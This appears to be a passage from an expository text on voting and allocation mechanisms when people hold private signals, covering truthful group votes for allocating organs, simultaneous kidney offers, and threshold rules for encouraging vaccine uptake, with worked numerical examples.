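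This changes the first step of Condorcet's argument. When a juror joins, the planner can keep *k* the same or raise it by one. For some kinds of signal, one of these choices makes the pivotal signal less informative, but they can't both do so. Removing a random member from the larger committee gives back the smaller one, so the old pivotal signal is a random mixture of the two possible new ones, and a mixture can't be better than both in every decision.

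As the jury grows, any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes, such as a half or two thirds, leads to the right decision under very mild conditions. Unanimity depends on the lowest few signals, so it works in a large jury only if a very low signal can be almost conclusive evidence of innocence. This is possible with normally distributed noise but not with some other common distributions, such as the logistic. It is also impossible with the two-valued signals in the table above, because a bad signal only multiplies the odds by 3/7.

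Di Tillio and colleagues also show that, in the limit, the second-lowest signal is more informative than the lowest, the third-lowest is more informative still, and so on. This suggests a simple improvement on unanimity, letting the group overrule one dissenter. In a very large committee with signals of precision 0.7, this raises the probability of a correct decision from 0.65 to 0.72.

### When most people's signals are wrong

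All these thresholds require the planner to know the prior and how reliable the signals are. Suppose 45% of people get a good signal if the object is good and 25% if it is bad. The signals are informative, but if everyone votes honestly, the majority votes "no" either way. A planner who knew these percentages could set the threshold at about 35%. Without them, the planner couldn't tell whether a "yes" share of 40% was high or low.

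A planner who doesn't know how common good signals are for good and bad objects may still be able to set the threshold using what voters know. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, ask people to predict what others will report, an idea they take from the "surprisingly popular" method of Prelec and colleagues. In this example, with a prior of 0.5, someone with a good signal expects 38% of people to have good signals, and someone with a bad signal expects 33%. The true share is 45% if the object is good, which is above everyone's prediction, and 25% if it is bad, which is below everyone's. The planner can therefore adopt the object when more people report good signals than voters predicted.

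Unlike Prelec and colleagues, Schoenebeck and Tao consider voters who care about the outcome and might lie to change it. They also allow some voters to favour or oppose the proposal whatever its quality. Their rule bases the decision on a median, arranged so that fewer than half of the voters want a different outcome. If those voters misreport, they can only move the median further from the outcome they want. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium in which even a group of voters acting together can't get a better result. The rule assumes that everyone knows how many voters are committed to each side, and Schoenebeck and Tao show that no mechanism can do as well in general without this knowledge.

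### Choosing among several projects

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. Cambridge, Massachusetts, allocates a million dollars a year this way, among about 20 projects. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026) studies such votes when residents have only a rough impression of whether each project will work. Each resident can approve as many projects as she likes.

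If projects cost the same and everyone votes honestly, several common rules almost certainly pick the best set in a large electorate, much as in Condorcet's theorem. With unequal costs, no rule can guarantee more than about half of the best possible value. In the worst case, one project that would take the whole budget competes with many cheap ones. The votes could be identical whether only the expensive project is good or all the projects are good but the cheap ones make a poorer first impression. In simulations of more typical cases, where the most expensive project could cost five times as much as the cheapest, the rules did considerably better than the theoretical worst-case ceiling of about 0.57.

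Getting residents to vote honestly is a bigger problem. Suppose a playground and a cycle path compete for one grant. Residents get a good impression of the playground 80% of the time if it is a good project and 40% if it is bad, and of the path 70% and 30% of the time. If residents vote on their impressions and only the playground is good, it should lead by 50 percentage points (80% to 30%). If only the path is good, it should lead by 30 (70% to 40%). A tie is very unlikely in both cases, but with a hundred other voters it is hundreds of millions of times more likely in the second. A resident who assumes that her vote will break a tie therefore approves the path and not the playground, whatever her own impressions.

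With two projects, honest voting in a large electorate can be an equilibrium only if ties are equally surprising in both directions, which requires an exact relationship among the four percentages. Signals that are equally reliable for good and bad projects satisfy this condition, so textbook examples can hide how rare it is. Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of percentages for votes with more projects. The corresponding condition held in 7 of them with five projects and two winners, and in 2 with six projects and three winners.

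### Advisers whose claims nobody can check

A threshold can also fail because the people reporting want a "yes" more than the planner does. A common remedy is to compare their reports, but this requires their information to overlap. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies advisers who each know a separate part of the answer, as when a marketing manager knows the demand for a product and a production manager knows its cost. Neither manager's report shows whether the other's is true.

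In one example, each of two advisers holds a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the object's quality is the sum of the two. If the planner accepts the object, she gains the sum and each adviser gains the sum plus 3, so the advisers always want acceptance. If the planner accepted every reported total of 0 or more, an adviser would overstate her number, since the lie could only turn a rejection into an acceptance. The solution is to reject negative totals, always accept a total of 0, and accept a total of 1 or 2 only a third of the time.

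An adviser who holds 0 then has nothing to gain by claiming 1. If she is honest, she gets 0, 3 or 4/3, depending on whether the other adviser holds −1, 0 or 1. If she claims 1, she gets 2, 1 or 4/3. Each set of payoffs adds up to 13/3. The planner expects to gain 4/27, or about 0.15, which is a third of what someone who could read both numbers would get, but a single adviser who knew the whole sum would have told the planner nothing useful.

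With very many advisers, the best rule accepts the object when the total of their reports is middling and rejects it when the total is low or extremely high. Honest reports almost never produce an extremely high total, but exaggeration makes one much more likely, so rejecting such totals deters lying well and does the planner little harm. However many advisers there are, the planner never reaches the accuracy of someone who could read everyone's information. In Condorcet's model each new voter brings new evidence, whereas here a larger group only divides the same evidence into smaller pieces.

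## Choosing the group size when the voters want the object

Committee members who all gain or lose together vote honestly at the right threshold, because a "yes" affects them only by changing the group's decision. If the object goes to just one of them, a "yes" is also a bid for it. This is why all twenty-five people in the opening example said "good" and the planner learned nothing. Kang and colleagues propose keeping the vote but making the group small enough that someone with a bad signal would rather decline.

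### The rules of the vote

The planner takes an odd number of people, *K*, from the front of the queue and asks each privately to vote "yes" or "no". If most vote "yes", the planner gives the object to one of the yes-voters, chosen at random. If not, nobody in the group gets it. The planner then publishes the votes, everyone updates their belief, and the planner asks a new group, possibly of a different size, from further down the queue. The process ends when a vote passes or the queue runs out.

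Payoffs are those of the running example, and everyone knows the prior μ and the precision *q*. Each agent belongs to only one group and starts with the same belief as the planner, so each group holds a new vote with an updated prior. We therefore only need to work out when a single vote is truthful.

### Which priors keep a group honest

Suppose everyone else in a group of *K* votes honestly. Let *P* be the probability that most of the group's signals are right:

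$$P=\sum_{y=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{y}q^{y}(1-q)^{K-y}.$$

A good object then wins the vote with probability *P* and a bad one with probability 1 − *P*.

An agent who says "yes" gets the object with probability 1/*y* if the vote passes with *y* yes-votes, counting hers. For that to happen, *y* − 1 of the other *K* − 1 agents must have good signals. If the object is good, her chance of getting it is therefore

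$$g=\sum_{y=(K+1)/2}^{K}\frac1y\binom{K-1}{y-1}q^{y-1}(1-q)^{K-y}.$$

This simplifies because

$$\frac1y\binom{K-1}{y-1}=\frac1K\binom{K}{y},$$

as writing out the factorials confirms. Substituting this and taking out a factor of 1/*q* leaves *P* inside the sum. The same steps work for a bad object, with *q* and 1 − *q* swapped:

$$g=\frac{P}{Kq},\qquad b=\frac{1-P}{K(1-q)}.$$

The same result follows more directly from symmetry. A good object goes to someone in the group with probability *P*, so each member gets it with probability *P*/*K*. An honest member can get it only when she says "yes", which she does with probability *q*.

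A "no" is worth 0. An agent with a good signal is therefore willing to say "yes" if μ*qg* is at least (1 − μ)(1 − *q*)*b*, and the formulas for *g* and *b* reduce this to μ ≥ 1 − *P*. An agent with a bad signal is willing to say "no" if μ(1 − *q*)*g* is at most (1 − μ)*qb*. The vote is truthful when both conditions hold:

$$\mu\ge 1-P\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\le\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{2}\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

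The lower limit means the vote must be worth holding. An honest group expects to gain μ*P* − (1 − μ)(1 − *P*) in total, which its members share equally.

The upper limit comes from what a liar would learn from winning. A passed vote is good news about the object, with a likelihood ratio of *P*/(1 − *P*). An agent with a bad signal who said "yes" has to divide this ratio by *q*/(1 − *q*) twice, once because one of the yes-votes was her own false one and once because her real signal is bad. If the resulting odds are still better than even, she wants the object and lies to get it.

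With *q* = 0.7, the limits are:

| Group size | Correctness (*P*) | Priors at which the vote is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 to 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.216 to 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.163 to 0.515 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.126 to 0.440 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.099 to 0.374 |
| 25 | 0.983 | 0.017 to 0.088 |

At the running example's prior of 0.55, a group of three votes honestly but a group of five does not. The planner should therefore ask three voters, which raises the probability of a correct decision from 0.721 under the queue to 0.784.

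As the group grows, the range of priors at which voters report truthfully moves down. Kang and colleagues prove that the ranges for neighbouring odd sizes always overlap, so every prior below *q* has at least one group size at which voters are truthful. Larger groups are more accurate, so the best single group is the largest truthful one, and its size falls as the prior rises.

### Why five voters are too many

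A five-member committee under majority rule would vote honestly at any prior between 0.3 and 0.7. The group here has the same people, signals and threshold, and differs only in who benefits. Consider an agent with a bad signal who says "yes" anyway, at a prior of 0.55:

| Others who say "yes" | Probability | Chance the object is good | Her chance of getting it | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
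| 0 or 1 | 0.456 | | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.34 | 1/3 | −0.028 |
| 3 | 0.191 | 0.74 | 1/4 | +0.023 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.94 | 1/5 | +0.015 |

Her vote is pivotal only when exactly two others say "yes". A committee member would consider only that case and would vote "no". Here, though, if three or four others say "yes", the vote passes anyway, and her own "yes" enters her in a lottery for an object that is probably good. Her gain from the lottery in those cases is slightly larger than her loss in the pivotal case, so she gains 0.011 by lying. In a group of three, the gain is 0.036 and the loss is 0.066, so she does better by being honest.

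The lottery makes everyone more inclined to vote "yes", which helps when the prior is low but does harm when it is high. With a prior of 0.05 and twenty-five voters, for example, an ordinary committee could not use majority rule, because a pivotal member with a good signal would put the chance of a good object at only 11% and vote "no". In the allocation vote she votes "yes", because a good object usually passes by a wide margin and she has a chance of winning it in those cases too.

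### Asking another group

Kang and colleagues turn this into a simple procedure:

1. Find the largest odd group size that is truthful at the current belief.
2. Ask that many people from the front of the remaining queue. If most say "yes", draw one of the yes-voters at random and stop.
3. Otherwise, multiply the odds by *q*/(1 − *q*) for each "yes" and divide them by the same amount for each "no". Return to step 1, unless too few people remain.

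They call it greedy, because it picks the best size for the current group without looking ahead.

In the running example, a first group of three fails in one of two ways. If one person says "yes", the belief drops to 0.34 and the next group has nine people. If nobody does, the belief drops to 0.09 and the next group has twenty-five. Group sizes never shrink, because every failed vote lowers the belief. Correctness after two rounds is

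$$0.55\times0.784+0.302\times0.901+0.169\times0.983=0.870,$$

where 0.302 and 0.169 are the probabilities of the two kinds of failure. On average, the planner asks about ten people.

Each extra group makes a correct decision more likely. If the planner stops at a belief of μ′ and discards the object, that decision is correct with probability 1 − μ′. Asking another group leads to the correct decision with probability *P*, and the lower limit on truthful priors guarantees that *P* > 1 − μ′.

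The first group gives away a bad object with probability 0.45 × 0.216, or about 10%, and no later vote can undo that. A truthful sequence of majority votes therefore cannot exceed a correctness of 0.903 at this prior, however long the queue is.

A problem can also arise in later rounds. Suppose all three people in the first group refuse, and thirteen of the next twenty-five say "yes". The vote passes, although the twenty-eight votes together put the chance of a good object at only 18%. A winner who saw the tally would hand the object back, so the planner has to make acceptance binding before revealing the count.

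### When voting beats the queue

The main theorem is that when the prior is below *q*, the greedy procedure has higher correctness than a queue, which offers the object to one person at a time. At priors of *q* or above, no voting mechanism of this kind is truthful, and all of them have the same correctness as the queue.

The comparison is easiest to see for priors between 0.5 and 0.6 in the example. There the queue depends on the first two agents' signals. If both are good or both are bad, the queue and a vote among three reach the same decision. If they differ, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), the queue hands over the object and is right with probability μ. The group consults a third person and is right with probability *q*. The vote's advantage is therefore

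$$2q(1-q)(q-\mu),$$

which is 0.063 in the running example.

For priors from 1 − *q* up to one half, the queue's outcome depends only on the first agent, and three honest voters are more accurate than one. Below 1 − *q*, the object is always discarded in the queue, which is the right decision with probability 1 − μ. Any truthful vote is more accurate than that, for the reason given above.

Priors just below *q*, from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example, are the hardest case. Only a one-person group votes honestly there, and it does worse than the queue unless a second group follows. At a prior of 0.65, the planner first asks one person. If she refuses, the belief falls to 0.44 and the planner asks a group of five. Correctness is 0.82, against 0.76 for the queue.

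Once the prior reaches *q*, even voters with a bad signal want the object, so everyone says "yes" and the object always goes to somebody.

Kang and colleagues computed correctness for a queue of 345 people at every prior, with precision *q* set to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. One group beat the queue at priors below *q*/2 + 1/4, and two groups beat it at every prior below *q*. Correctness tended to fall as the prior rose because the groups got smaller, so the planner did worst with fairly promising objects. A planner who could read all 345 signals would almost never be wrong. When the prior is just below *q* = 0.7, such a planner would be right about 1.43 times as often as the best single group and 1.19 times as often as two groups. These figures assume that voters behave as the theory predicts, so they show the design's potential but don't test it.

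### Other thresholds and even-sized groups

Kang and colleagues consider only majority votes in odd-sized groups. They explain that the restriction to odd sizes is technical and that a suitable random tie-break would remove it. At the running example's prior, the restriction excludes a group of four that needs two yes-votes, which is truthful and has a correctness of 0.797, slightly better than three voters under majority rule.

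The derivation above works for any rule based on the number of yes-votes, provided the object goes to a random yes-voter. *P* and 1 − *P* are replaced with the probabilities that a good object and a bad one are allocated under the rule. In the example, agents with bad signals stay honest if the first probability is at most 4.45 times the second. Majority rule with five voters exceeds this limit, with a ratio of 5.13.

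The planner can fix this by deliberately making a few mistakes. Suppose five people vote, a majority wins as before, and the planner also hands over the object 9% of the time when exactly two say "yes". Someone with a bad signal who lies now risks winning an object that only one of the other four liked, which is good with probability 0.09. This risk is just enough to keep her honest, and the decision is correct with probability 0.831, compared with 0.784 for three voters. When advisers always want acceptance, the planner similarly makes some wrong decisions to discourage exaggeration.

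Correctness under this approach cannot exceed 0.90. Even if the group were so large that its votes revealed the quality for certain, the planner would have to give away 22% of bad objects to satisfy the condition.

### Unequal voters and other complications

The design is sensitive to differences between voters. Suppose two of the three voters have signals of precision 0.7 and the third voter's signal has precision below about 0.655. The third voter then does better by saying "yes" whatever her signal. The other two stay honest, but a single "yes" from either is now enough to pass the vote, so correctness falls back to 0.721, the same as the queue's.

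A similar problem arises if one party controls several votes. A transplant centre often decides for several patients on the same list. Suppose a centre casts the votes of two of the three patients in a group, and its one assessment of the organ is unfavourable. It does best to vote "yes" for one patient and "no" for the other. The vote then passes only if the third patient's centre says "yes", in which case the first centre has a one-half chance of getting an organ that is good with probability 0.55. Correctness is again 0.721. The planner could prevent this by counting one vote per centre.

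The planner also needs to know the voters' prior probability that the object is good. A group of three stops being honest if this prior is above 0.6, and 0.55 is close to that. A planner who is unsure of the prior can choose a smaller group, with some loss of accuracy.

Publishing the votes between rounds matters less. Kang and colleagues assume published votes to simplify the analysis, since people who don't know the earlier tallies have to average over all the possibilities. With two rounds the averaging is easy. If people learn only that the first group turned the object down, they put the chance that it is good at 0.25, and the planner can ask thirteen people next. Correctness is 0.873, slightly better than with published votes, and the second group is a little smaller on average.

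Having two identical objects, such as a donor's two kidneys, does not affect whether voters are honest in a group of three or more. A vote passes only if at least two people vote yes, so everyone's chance of receiving an object doubles.

Kang and colleagues leave out future objects, which affect whether voters are honest. A patient who accepts a kidney gives up her place in the queue and the chance of a better kidney, so a false "yes" is less attractive. In the running example, five voters would be honest under ordinary majority rule if a place in the queue were worth between 0.07 and 0.73, on a scale where a good object is worth 1. If it were worth more, even people with good signals would refuse. A planner may therefore be able to use larger groups for real waiting lists than the model suggests, but would need an estimate of what waiting is worth.

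The mechanism remains a proposal. In 2026, five years after the paper first appeared at a conference, Monachou's website listed it as under major revision at *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*. The publications page of Koren, a coauthor, lists a 2025 online experiment on crowdfunding, a related problem because a purchase goes ahead only if enough people join. Neither page lists an experiment on batch voting.

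### Organ offers to many patients at once

Organ services already make group offers, but without a vote. In the US, provisional offers go to several patients at once, but final offers then go out one at a time, in order of priority.

A faster method is to offer the organ to several centres with the same deadline and give it to the highest-priority patient who accepts. The UK's fast track works this way. According to Ashlagi and Roth's survey, it can start after refusals or after a set time on ice (12 hours for a kidney, 6 for other organs), and centres have 45 minutes to respond. In Israel's informal version, a WhatsApp message goes to every transplant centre.

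Simultaneous offers save time, but in theory they don't prevent herding. Suppose the planner asks everyone in the running example at once and gives the object to the highest-ranked person who accepts. The third person's "yes" counts only if the two people above her have said "no". She should therefore decline, as she would in a queue after two refusals. If everyone reasons this way, the outcome is the same as in a queue. If people instead follow their own signals, the planner places more objects, including more bad ones, as Doval and colleagues found when they simulated hiding patients' places in the queue. A majority requirement avoids both results, because one favourable opinion is not enough to place the object.

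The evidence for simultaneous offers is mostly about speed. Mankowski, Raghavan and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated Impact of the Number of Simultaneous Offers on Kidney Delay*, simulated 3,090 kidneys using US data from 2010. Each round lasted an hour, and they assumed that each hour of delay added five percentage points to the chance of discard. These are the discard rates for offers made nationally:

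| Centres asked per round | 1 | 5 | 15 | 20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better kidneys | 89% | 55% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Worst-band kidneys | 98% | 71% | 18% | 17% | 16% |

Much of this improvement follows from the set-up, because the simulation counted a kidney as discarded after ten rounds, so with one centre per round only ten centres could consider it. Still, most of the gain came from asking roughly fifteen centres, and asking all of them added little.

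When an organ is offered to a group, a surgeon may assess it, accept it, and then lose it to a patient with higher priority. In regional rounds of ten centres, Mankowski and colleagues put the chance of this at 38% for the best kidneys and 7% for the worst band. The wasted work is therefore concentrated on kidneys that are easy to place anyway, so larger groups make most sense for the doubtful ones. The voting mechanism also uses larger groups for less promising objects, but it does so to keep voters honest.

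*Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* (2025) sets the group size separately for each kidney. Its model uses records of 20 million offers from 16,408 donors to estimate how many offers a kidney will need before someone accepts. In simulations, this cut the average delay in placing a kidney from 17.4 hours to 1.6. According to the study, some centres receive up to 700 offers a month, and tired doctors may judge later offers less carefully.

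Offer records show how people answered under the old rules, and a change in the rules may change the answers. In their survey, Ashlagi and Roth criticise the standard simulation tools for holding acceptance behaviour fixed. A surgeon who expects to lose most of the organs she accepts may stop assessing them properly, which would make her "yes" or "no" less informative.

### Reading refusals as votes

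A planner can learn something like a vote count from refusals that centres make anyway. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) reports research on US kidney refusals in 2022 and 2023, 69% of which came from centres refusing for several patients at once. The risk that a kidney would go unused was 28% before any refusal. It rose to 35% after one centre refused for several patients before surgeons recovered the organ, and to 88% after five centres did so.

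A refusal for a single patient had the opposite effect, lowering the risk from 28% to 12%. Ashlagi and Roth suggest that surgeons may first ask whether a kidney would suit any of their patients, and consider the particular patient only if it would. A refusal for one patient would then imply a favourable opinion of the kidney. A planner who counted all refusals alike would wrongly treat it as evidence against the kidney.

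One proposal is an adaptive list, which would choose the next patient using everything known at the latest refusal. The present US system fixes the order before the first offer, so a kidney from a young donor is still offered first to young patients even after a poor biopsy. Updating the list after each refusal resembles the updating step in the voting mechanism, but it changes who gets the next offer rather than how many people the planner asks.

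Doval and colleagues simulated offering lungs first to the patients most likely to accept. This placed organs faster and raised the average benefit to recipients, but placed slightly fewer organs overall, because refusals by the keenest patients discourage later patients more. Starting with the patients least likely to accept placed more lungs but took longer and helped each recipient less.

### Who loses their place

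In the US, organisations that fear an organ will go to waste can offer it out of sequence, passing over patients with higher priority. They often phone a transplant centre and let it choose the recipient. National offer data don't include these calls, according to the survey by Ashlagi and Roth, and *Out of Sequence Offers* reports that the resulting transplants are highly concentrated in a few centres. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, told the university's CU Anschutz medical campus that no transparent policy governs the practice, which leaves room for bias. The federal agency responsible for transplants has called for a standard process that makes offers to patients, possibly in batches, rather than to centres.

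Kang and colleagues concede a related objection to their mechanism, that replacing the queue with the vote doesn't benefit everyone. The random draw can pass over the person at the front of the queue, and in the running example her loss is large. The table shows the expected payoff of each of the first three people under the queue and under two versions of the vote.

| Place in the queue | One offer at a time | Vote, random yes-voter wins | Vote, highest-ranked yes-voter wins |
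|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.282 |
| Second | 0.021 | 0.111 | 0.053 |
| Third | 0 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Total | 0.271 | 0.334 | 0.334 |

The random draw reduces the first person's expected payoff by more than half. But the gain in accuracy comes from the vote, so the planner can keep it by giving the object to the highest-ranked yes-voter instead. Correctness is still 0.784, and the first person does better than she did in the queue because she no longer ends up with an object that both of the others thought was bad.

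In this version, the third person can never win, because there is no majority if the first two refuse. She therefore has no reason to vote carefully. Using the random draw one time in ten would give her a reason, and all three would still do better than in the queue. The first person is also more tempted to lie, because she now gets the object for certain if the vote passes. The vote is truthful only up to a prior of 0.567, instead of 0.600, so there is little margin at 0.55.

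This version, with its priority rule, is the UK fast track plus a majority requirement. Whether a transplant service should add that requirement depends on what a "bad" organ means. If a bad organ would harm the recipient, a second opinion is worth having. If it would work less well than others but still be better than dialysis, requiring a majority could waste organs that one patient would gladly have accepted.

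## Using other people's reports to decide who receives a good

Kang and colleagues designed their group vote for a single object that several people might want. A health authority with plenty of vaccine instead faces the problem that people who doubt the vaccine will refuse it. The authority wants as many people as possible to be willing to take it because each vaccination also protects others, but each person cares only about whether it is good for her.

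Sato and Shirakawa study this planner in a paper they revised in November 2026. There is a copy for everyone, and the copies are equally likely to be all good, worth 1 each, or all bad, worth −1 each. Each agent has a private belief about the quality and refuses a copy if she expects to lose by taking it. The planner can't pay anyone. If the planner ignored what other agents know, only agents who think the copies are more likely good than bad would take one. The planner's one tool is to serve an agent only when the other agents' reports are favourable enough, which makes getting a copy good news about its quality.

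### Persuading pessimists without tempting optimists

Suppose some agents believe the good is high quality with probability 0.3, and others believe it is with probability 0.7. For each agent, the planner can consult one other agent, whose signal has precision 0.8.

A pessimist who is offered a copy outright refuses it, because she expects to lose 0.4. If the planner serves her only when the other agent has a good signal, she expects

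$$0.3\times0.8-0.7\times0.2=0.10$$

and accepts. But the optimists can ask for the same terms. An optimist who takes a copy outright expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. If she pretends to be a pessimist, she expects

$$0.7\times0.8-0.3\times0.2=0.50.$$

She would miss 20% of good copies but avoid 80% of bad ones. The planner, who wanted to serve her for certain, now serves her only 62% of the time.

With only these two kinds of agent, the planner can solve the problem by making the pessimists' terms a little worse. Suppose a pessimist gets a copy with probability 5/6 after a good signal and 1/6 after a bad one. Her expected payoff is then 0, so she is just willing to take part. An optimist who imitates her has an expected payoff of 0.40, so he is just willing to be honest. Pessimists get a copy 42% of the time, and optimists always get one.

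This remedy doesn't extend to extreme pessimists. Sato and Shirakawa prove that if beliefs range from 0 to 1, the best mechanism never serves agents with low enough beliefs, even when the other agents' reports would have convinced them.

### The threshold structure

To an agent, any terms the planner offers come down to two numbers, her chance *g* of getting a copy if the good is good and her chance *b* if it is bad. With belief *s*, she values them at

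$$s\,g-(1-s)\,b,$$

which is a straight line in *s*. A mechanism is a menu of such lines, and each agent picks the one that is highest at her belief.

The main theorem says that the planner can always do best with a simple kind of menu. It divides agents into groups by belief, and everyone in a group faces the same rule:

$$\text{serve her with probability }\kappa\text{ if }LR(\text{others' reports})\ge\tau.$$

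*LR* is the likelihood ratio of all the other agents' reports. Raising τ makes receiving a copy stronger evidence that the good is high quality, while changing κ only affects how many copies the planner hands out.

The proof bounds each agent's expected payoff. It can't exceed what she would expect if the planner served her exactly when all the evidence, including hers, favoured the good. In the best mechanism, it is also at least what she would expect from deciding alone. If some agents expected less, the planner could add "take a copy whatever the others say" to the menu, and everyone who switched to it would be served for certain. Threshold rules can produce any convex payoff curve between these bounds, so the planner only has to choose a curve. The theorem still holds if the planner also gives some weight to the agents' own payoffs.

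The menu becomes simpler if the density of beliefs is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, as with uniform and bell-shaped distributions. There are then two cutoffs. Agents with beliefs below the lower cutoff get nothing, those between the cutoffs all face the same threshold, and those above the upper cutoff get a copy exactly when the combined evidence favours the good.

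Sato and Shirakawa illustrate this with two agents whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the planner serves a middle agent whenever the other's belief is at least *c*. With belief *s*, she expects (1 − *c*)(2*s* − 1 + *c*), which is zero at *s* = (1 − *c*)/2. This is the lower cutoff, and the upper one is 1 − *c*. Averaging over all beliefs, an agent's chance of a copy is

$$\frac12+\frac{c(1-c)^3}{4},$$

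which is highest at *c* = 1/4. The cutoffs are therefore 3/8 and 3/4.

This rule can deny an agent a good that is probably high quality, and it can give an agent one that is probably low quality. If the two agents' beliefs are 0.3 and 0.9, their combined evidence makes the good 79% likely to be high quality, yet the agent with belief 0.3 gets nothing. If the beliefs are 0.4 and 0.3, the good is only 22% likely to be high quality, yet the agent with belief 0.4 gets a copy. She accepts it because she knows only that the other agent's belief is at least 1/4.

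### Large populations

As the number of agents grows, their combined reports reveal the quality almost perfectly. For any smooth distribution of beliefs, a menu with two cutoffs then approaches the best possible result. Agents above the upper cutoff always get a copy, those below the lower cutoff never do, and those in between all face the same threshold rule.

When beliefs are uniformly distributed, the top group disappears and the lower cutoff falls to 1/4. Everyone above the cutoff gets a copy for certain if quality is good and with probability 1/3 if it is bad. The planner could get the same result by publicly recommending the good with these probabilities and letting people choose. An agent with a belief of 1/4 would be indifferent between taking a recommended good and declining it.

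This also explains why the planner excludes people who could be convinced. Someone with a belief of 0.1 would accept a copy if the planner promised to give her one only when the reports showed it was good. But everyone else would prefer that promise to their own terms, so the planner would no longer give out any bad copies.

The table compares this rule with two simpler ones for evenly spread beliefs.

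| Rule | Two agents: chance of a copy | Two agents: average payoff | Very many agents: chance of a copy | Very many agents: average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Serve an agent when all the evidence favours the good | 50% | 0.33 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Best rule for placing copies | 53% | 0.30 | 56% | 0.38 |

The best rule allocates only slightly more copies of the good, and in a large population agents lose a quarter of what they could have gained from full information. A planner who expects the good to protect others may accept that loss, but one who cares mainly about the recipients should give people the good when the evidence is favourable.

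If honesty must remain each agent's best choice even after she learns the others' beliefs, the best the planner can do is also to serve people when the evidence is favourable. The planner's extra placements depend on agents not knowing the others' exact reports. An agent with a belief of 0.4 would regret having reported honestly if she learned that the other agent's belief was 0.3.

### When to hide earlier choices

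The same theory applies when agents decide in turn whether to accept a copy of the good, and the planner chooses whose earlier decisions each agent sees. For any choice the planner makes, some truthful mechanism could produce the same result. The best truthful mechanism therefore does at least as well as any choice of who sees what.

Sometimes the planner reaches this limit by hiding everything. Let *f* be the density of beliefs. Sato and Shirakawa show that it is best to let everyone decide alone if *f* never falls between 0 and 1/2, is log-concave above 1/2, and satisfies

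$$\int_{1/2}^{1}(1-s)\,f(s)\,ds\;\ge\;\tfrac14 f\!\left(\tfrac12\right).$$

Letting everyone decide alone is best only if, roughly, many agents have beliefs just above one half. These agents already accept but expect to gain very little, so almost any cautious terms that attract pessimists would attract them too. By offering such terms, the planner would lose many certain acceptances to gain a few uncertain ones. Evenly spread beliefs fail this condition, since its left side is 1/8 and its right side is 1/4. If the density is log-concave over its whole range, letting everyone decide alone is never best.

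This supports using secrecy to prevent cascades, but it applies to a planner who wants acceptances and has enough copies for everyone. The planner must also know the distribution of beliefs, which is hard to estimate from people's choices alone.

### Charging a waiting time

Imposing a burden such as a longer wait makes people less willing to accept the good, but it can still be useful when it depends on other agents' reports, because it then weighs more heavily on some agents than on others.

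In the example with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, suppose the planner serves a pessimist only after a good signal and makes her wait whenever she is served. Suppose the wait lowers her payoff by 0.2. She thinks a good signal has probability 0.38, so she expects 0.10 − 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.02 and still accepts. An optimist, who thinks a good signal has probability 0.62, would expect 0.50 − 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.38 from imitating the pessimist, which is less than the 0.40 she gets by reporting honestly. Any reduction between about 0.16 and 0.26 would work.

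The optimist always gets a copy without waiting, while the pessimist gets one less often and has to wait. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, bidders with a better chance of winning pay more. Here the wait is meant to stop people from understating their beliefs, so it is attached to the option for pessimists. Sato and Shirakawa find the same pattern in large populations. The most optimistic agents always get a copy and pay nothing. The most pessimistic get one only when all the evidence favours the good, and then pay almost as much as a good copy is worth.

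When the designer can impose burdens such as waiting, the best mechanism excludes almost nobody. The improvement from using burdens can be slight, though. If optimists are always served, the best combination of waiting and rationing serves pessimists 43% of the time, compared with 42% without waiting.

### Personal needs and limited supply

People also differ in how much they need a good. Suppose an agent gains 1 + ε from a good copy and loses 1 − ε from a bad one, where ε is private. The planner can treat her as if she had no special need and her belief were

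$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)s}{(1+\varepsilon)s+(1-\varepsilon)(1-s)}.$$

For example, someone with a belief of 0.3 and ε = 0.4 behaves like someone with a belief of 0.5. Both would choose the same terms from any menu, so the planner can't tell them apart.

Limited supply makes the problem harder. If the planner only has to stay within a budget on average, reducing every κ in proportion is enough. If the planner has a fixed number of copies, agents compete, and winning one may be bad news, because someone who wins for having the highest belief learns that everyone else was less confident. Sato and Shirakawa suggest that the best mechanism might have to favour less confident agents in some cases, but they leave this problem open.

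One hypothetical scheme for vaccines has several centres where doctors apply different standards of evidence before recommending the vaccine, so people can choose a centre according to their own doubts. The scheme is described as a first approximation to the best mechanism.

### Reports that are too good to be true

All these designs rely on agents not wanting a low-quality good. Some agents want the good whatever its quality, as when a department asks head office for equipment. The planner can't use a favourable offer to persuade such an agent of anything, but can still check her report against related information.

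*Allocation With Correlated Information* (Kattwinkel, 2020) studies a planner who privately knows the cost of a good and an agent who privately knows its value. If high values tend to go with low costs, the planner does best to decide on cost alone. If high values tend to go with high costs, asking the agent helps, but the planner must sometimes refuse the most attractive deals.

Suppose the equipment is worth 3 or 6 to the firm, with equal probability, and costs 1 or 5. The cost is 5 with probability 0.8 if the value is 6 and 0.2 if the value is 3. Ideally, the firm would buy unless the value is 3 and the cost is 5. But a department whose project is worth 3 would then claim it is worth 6, because that raises its chance of getting the equipment from 0.8 to 1.

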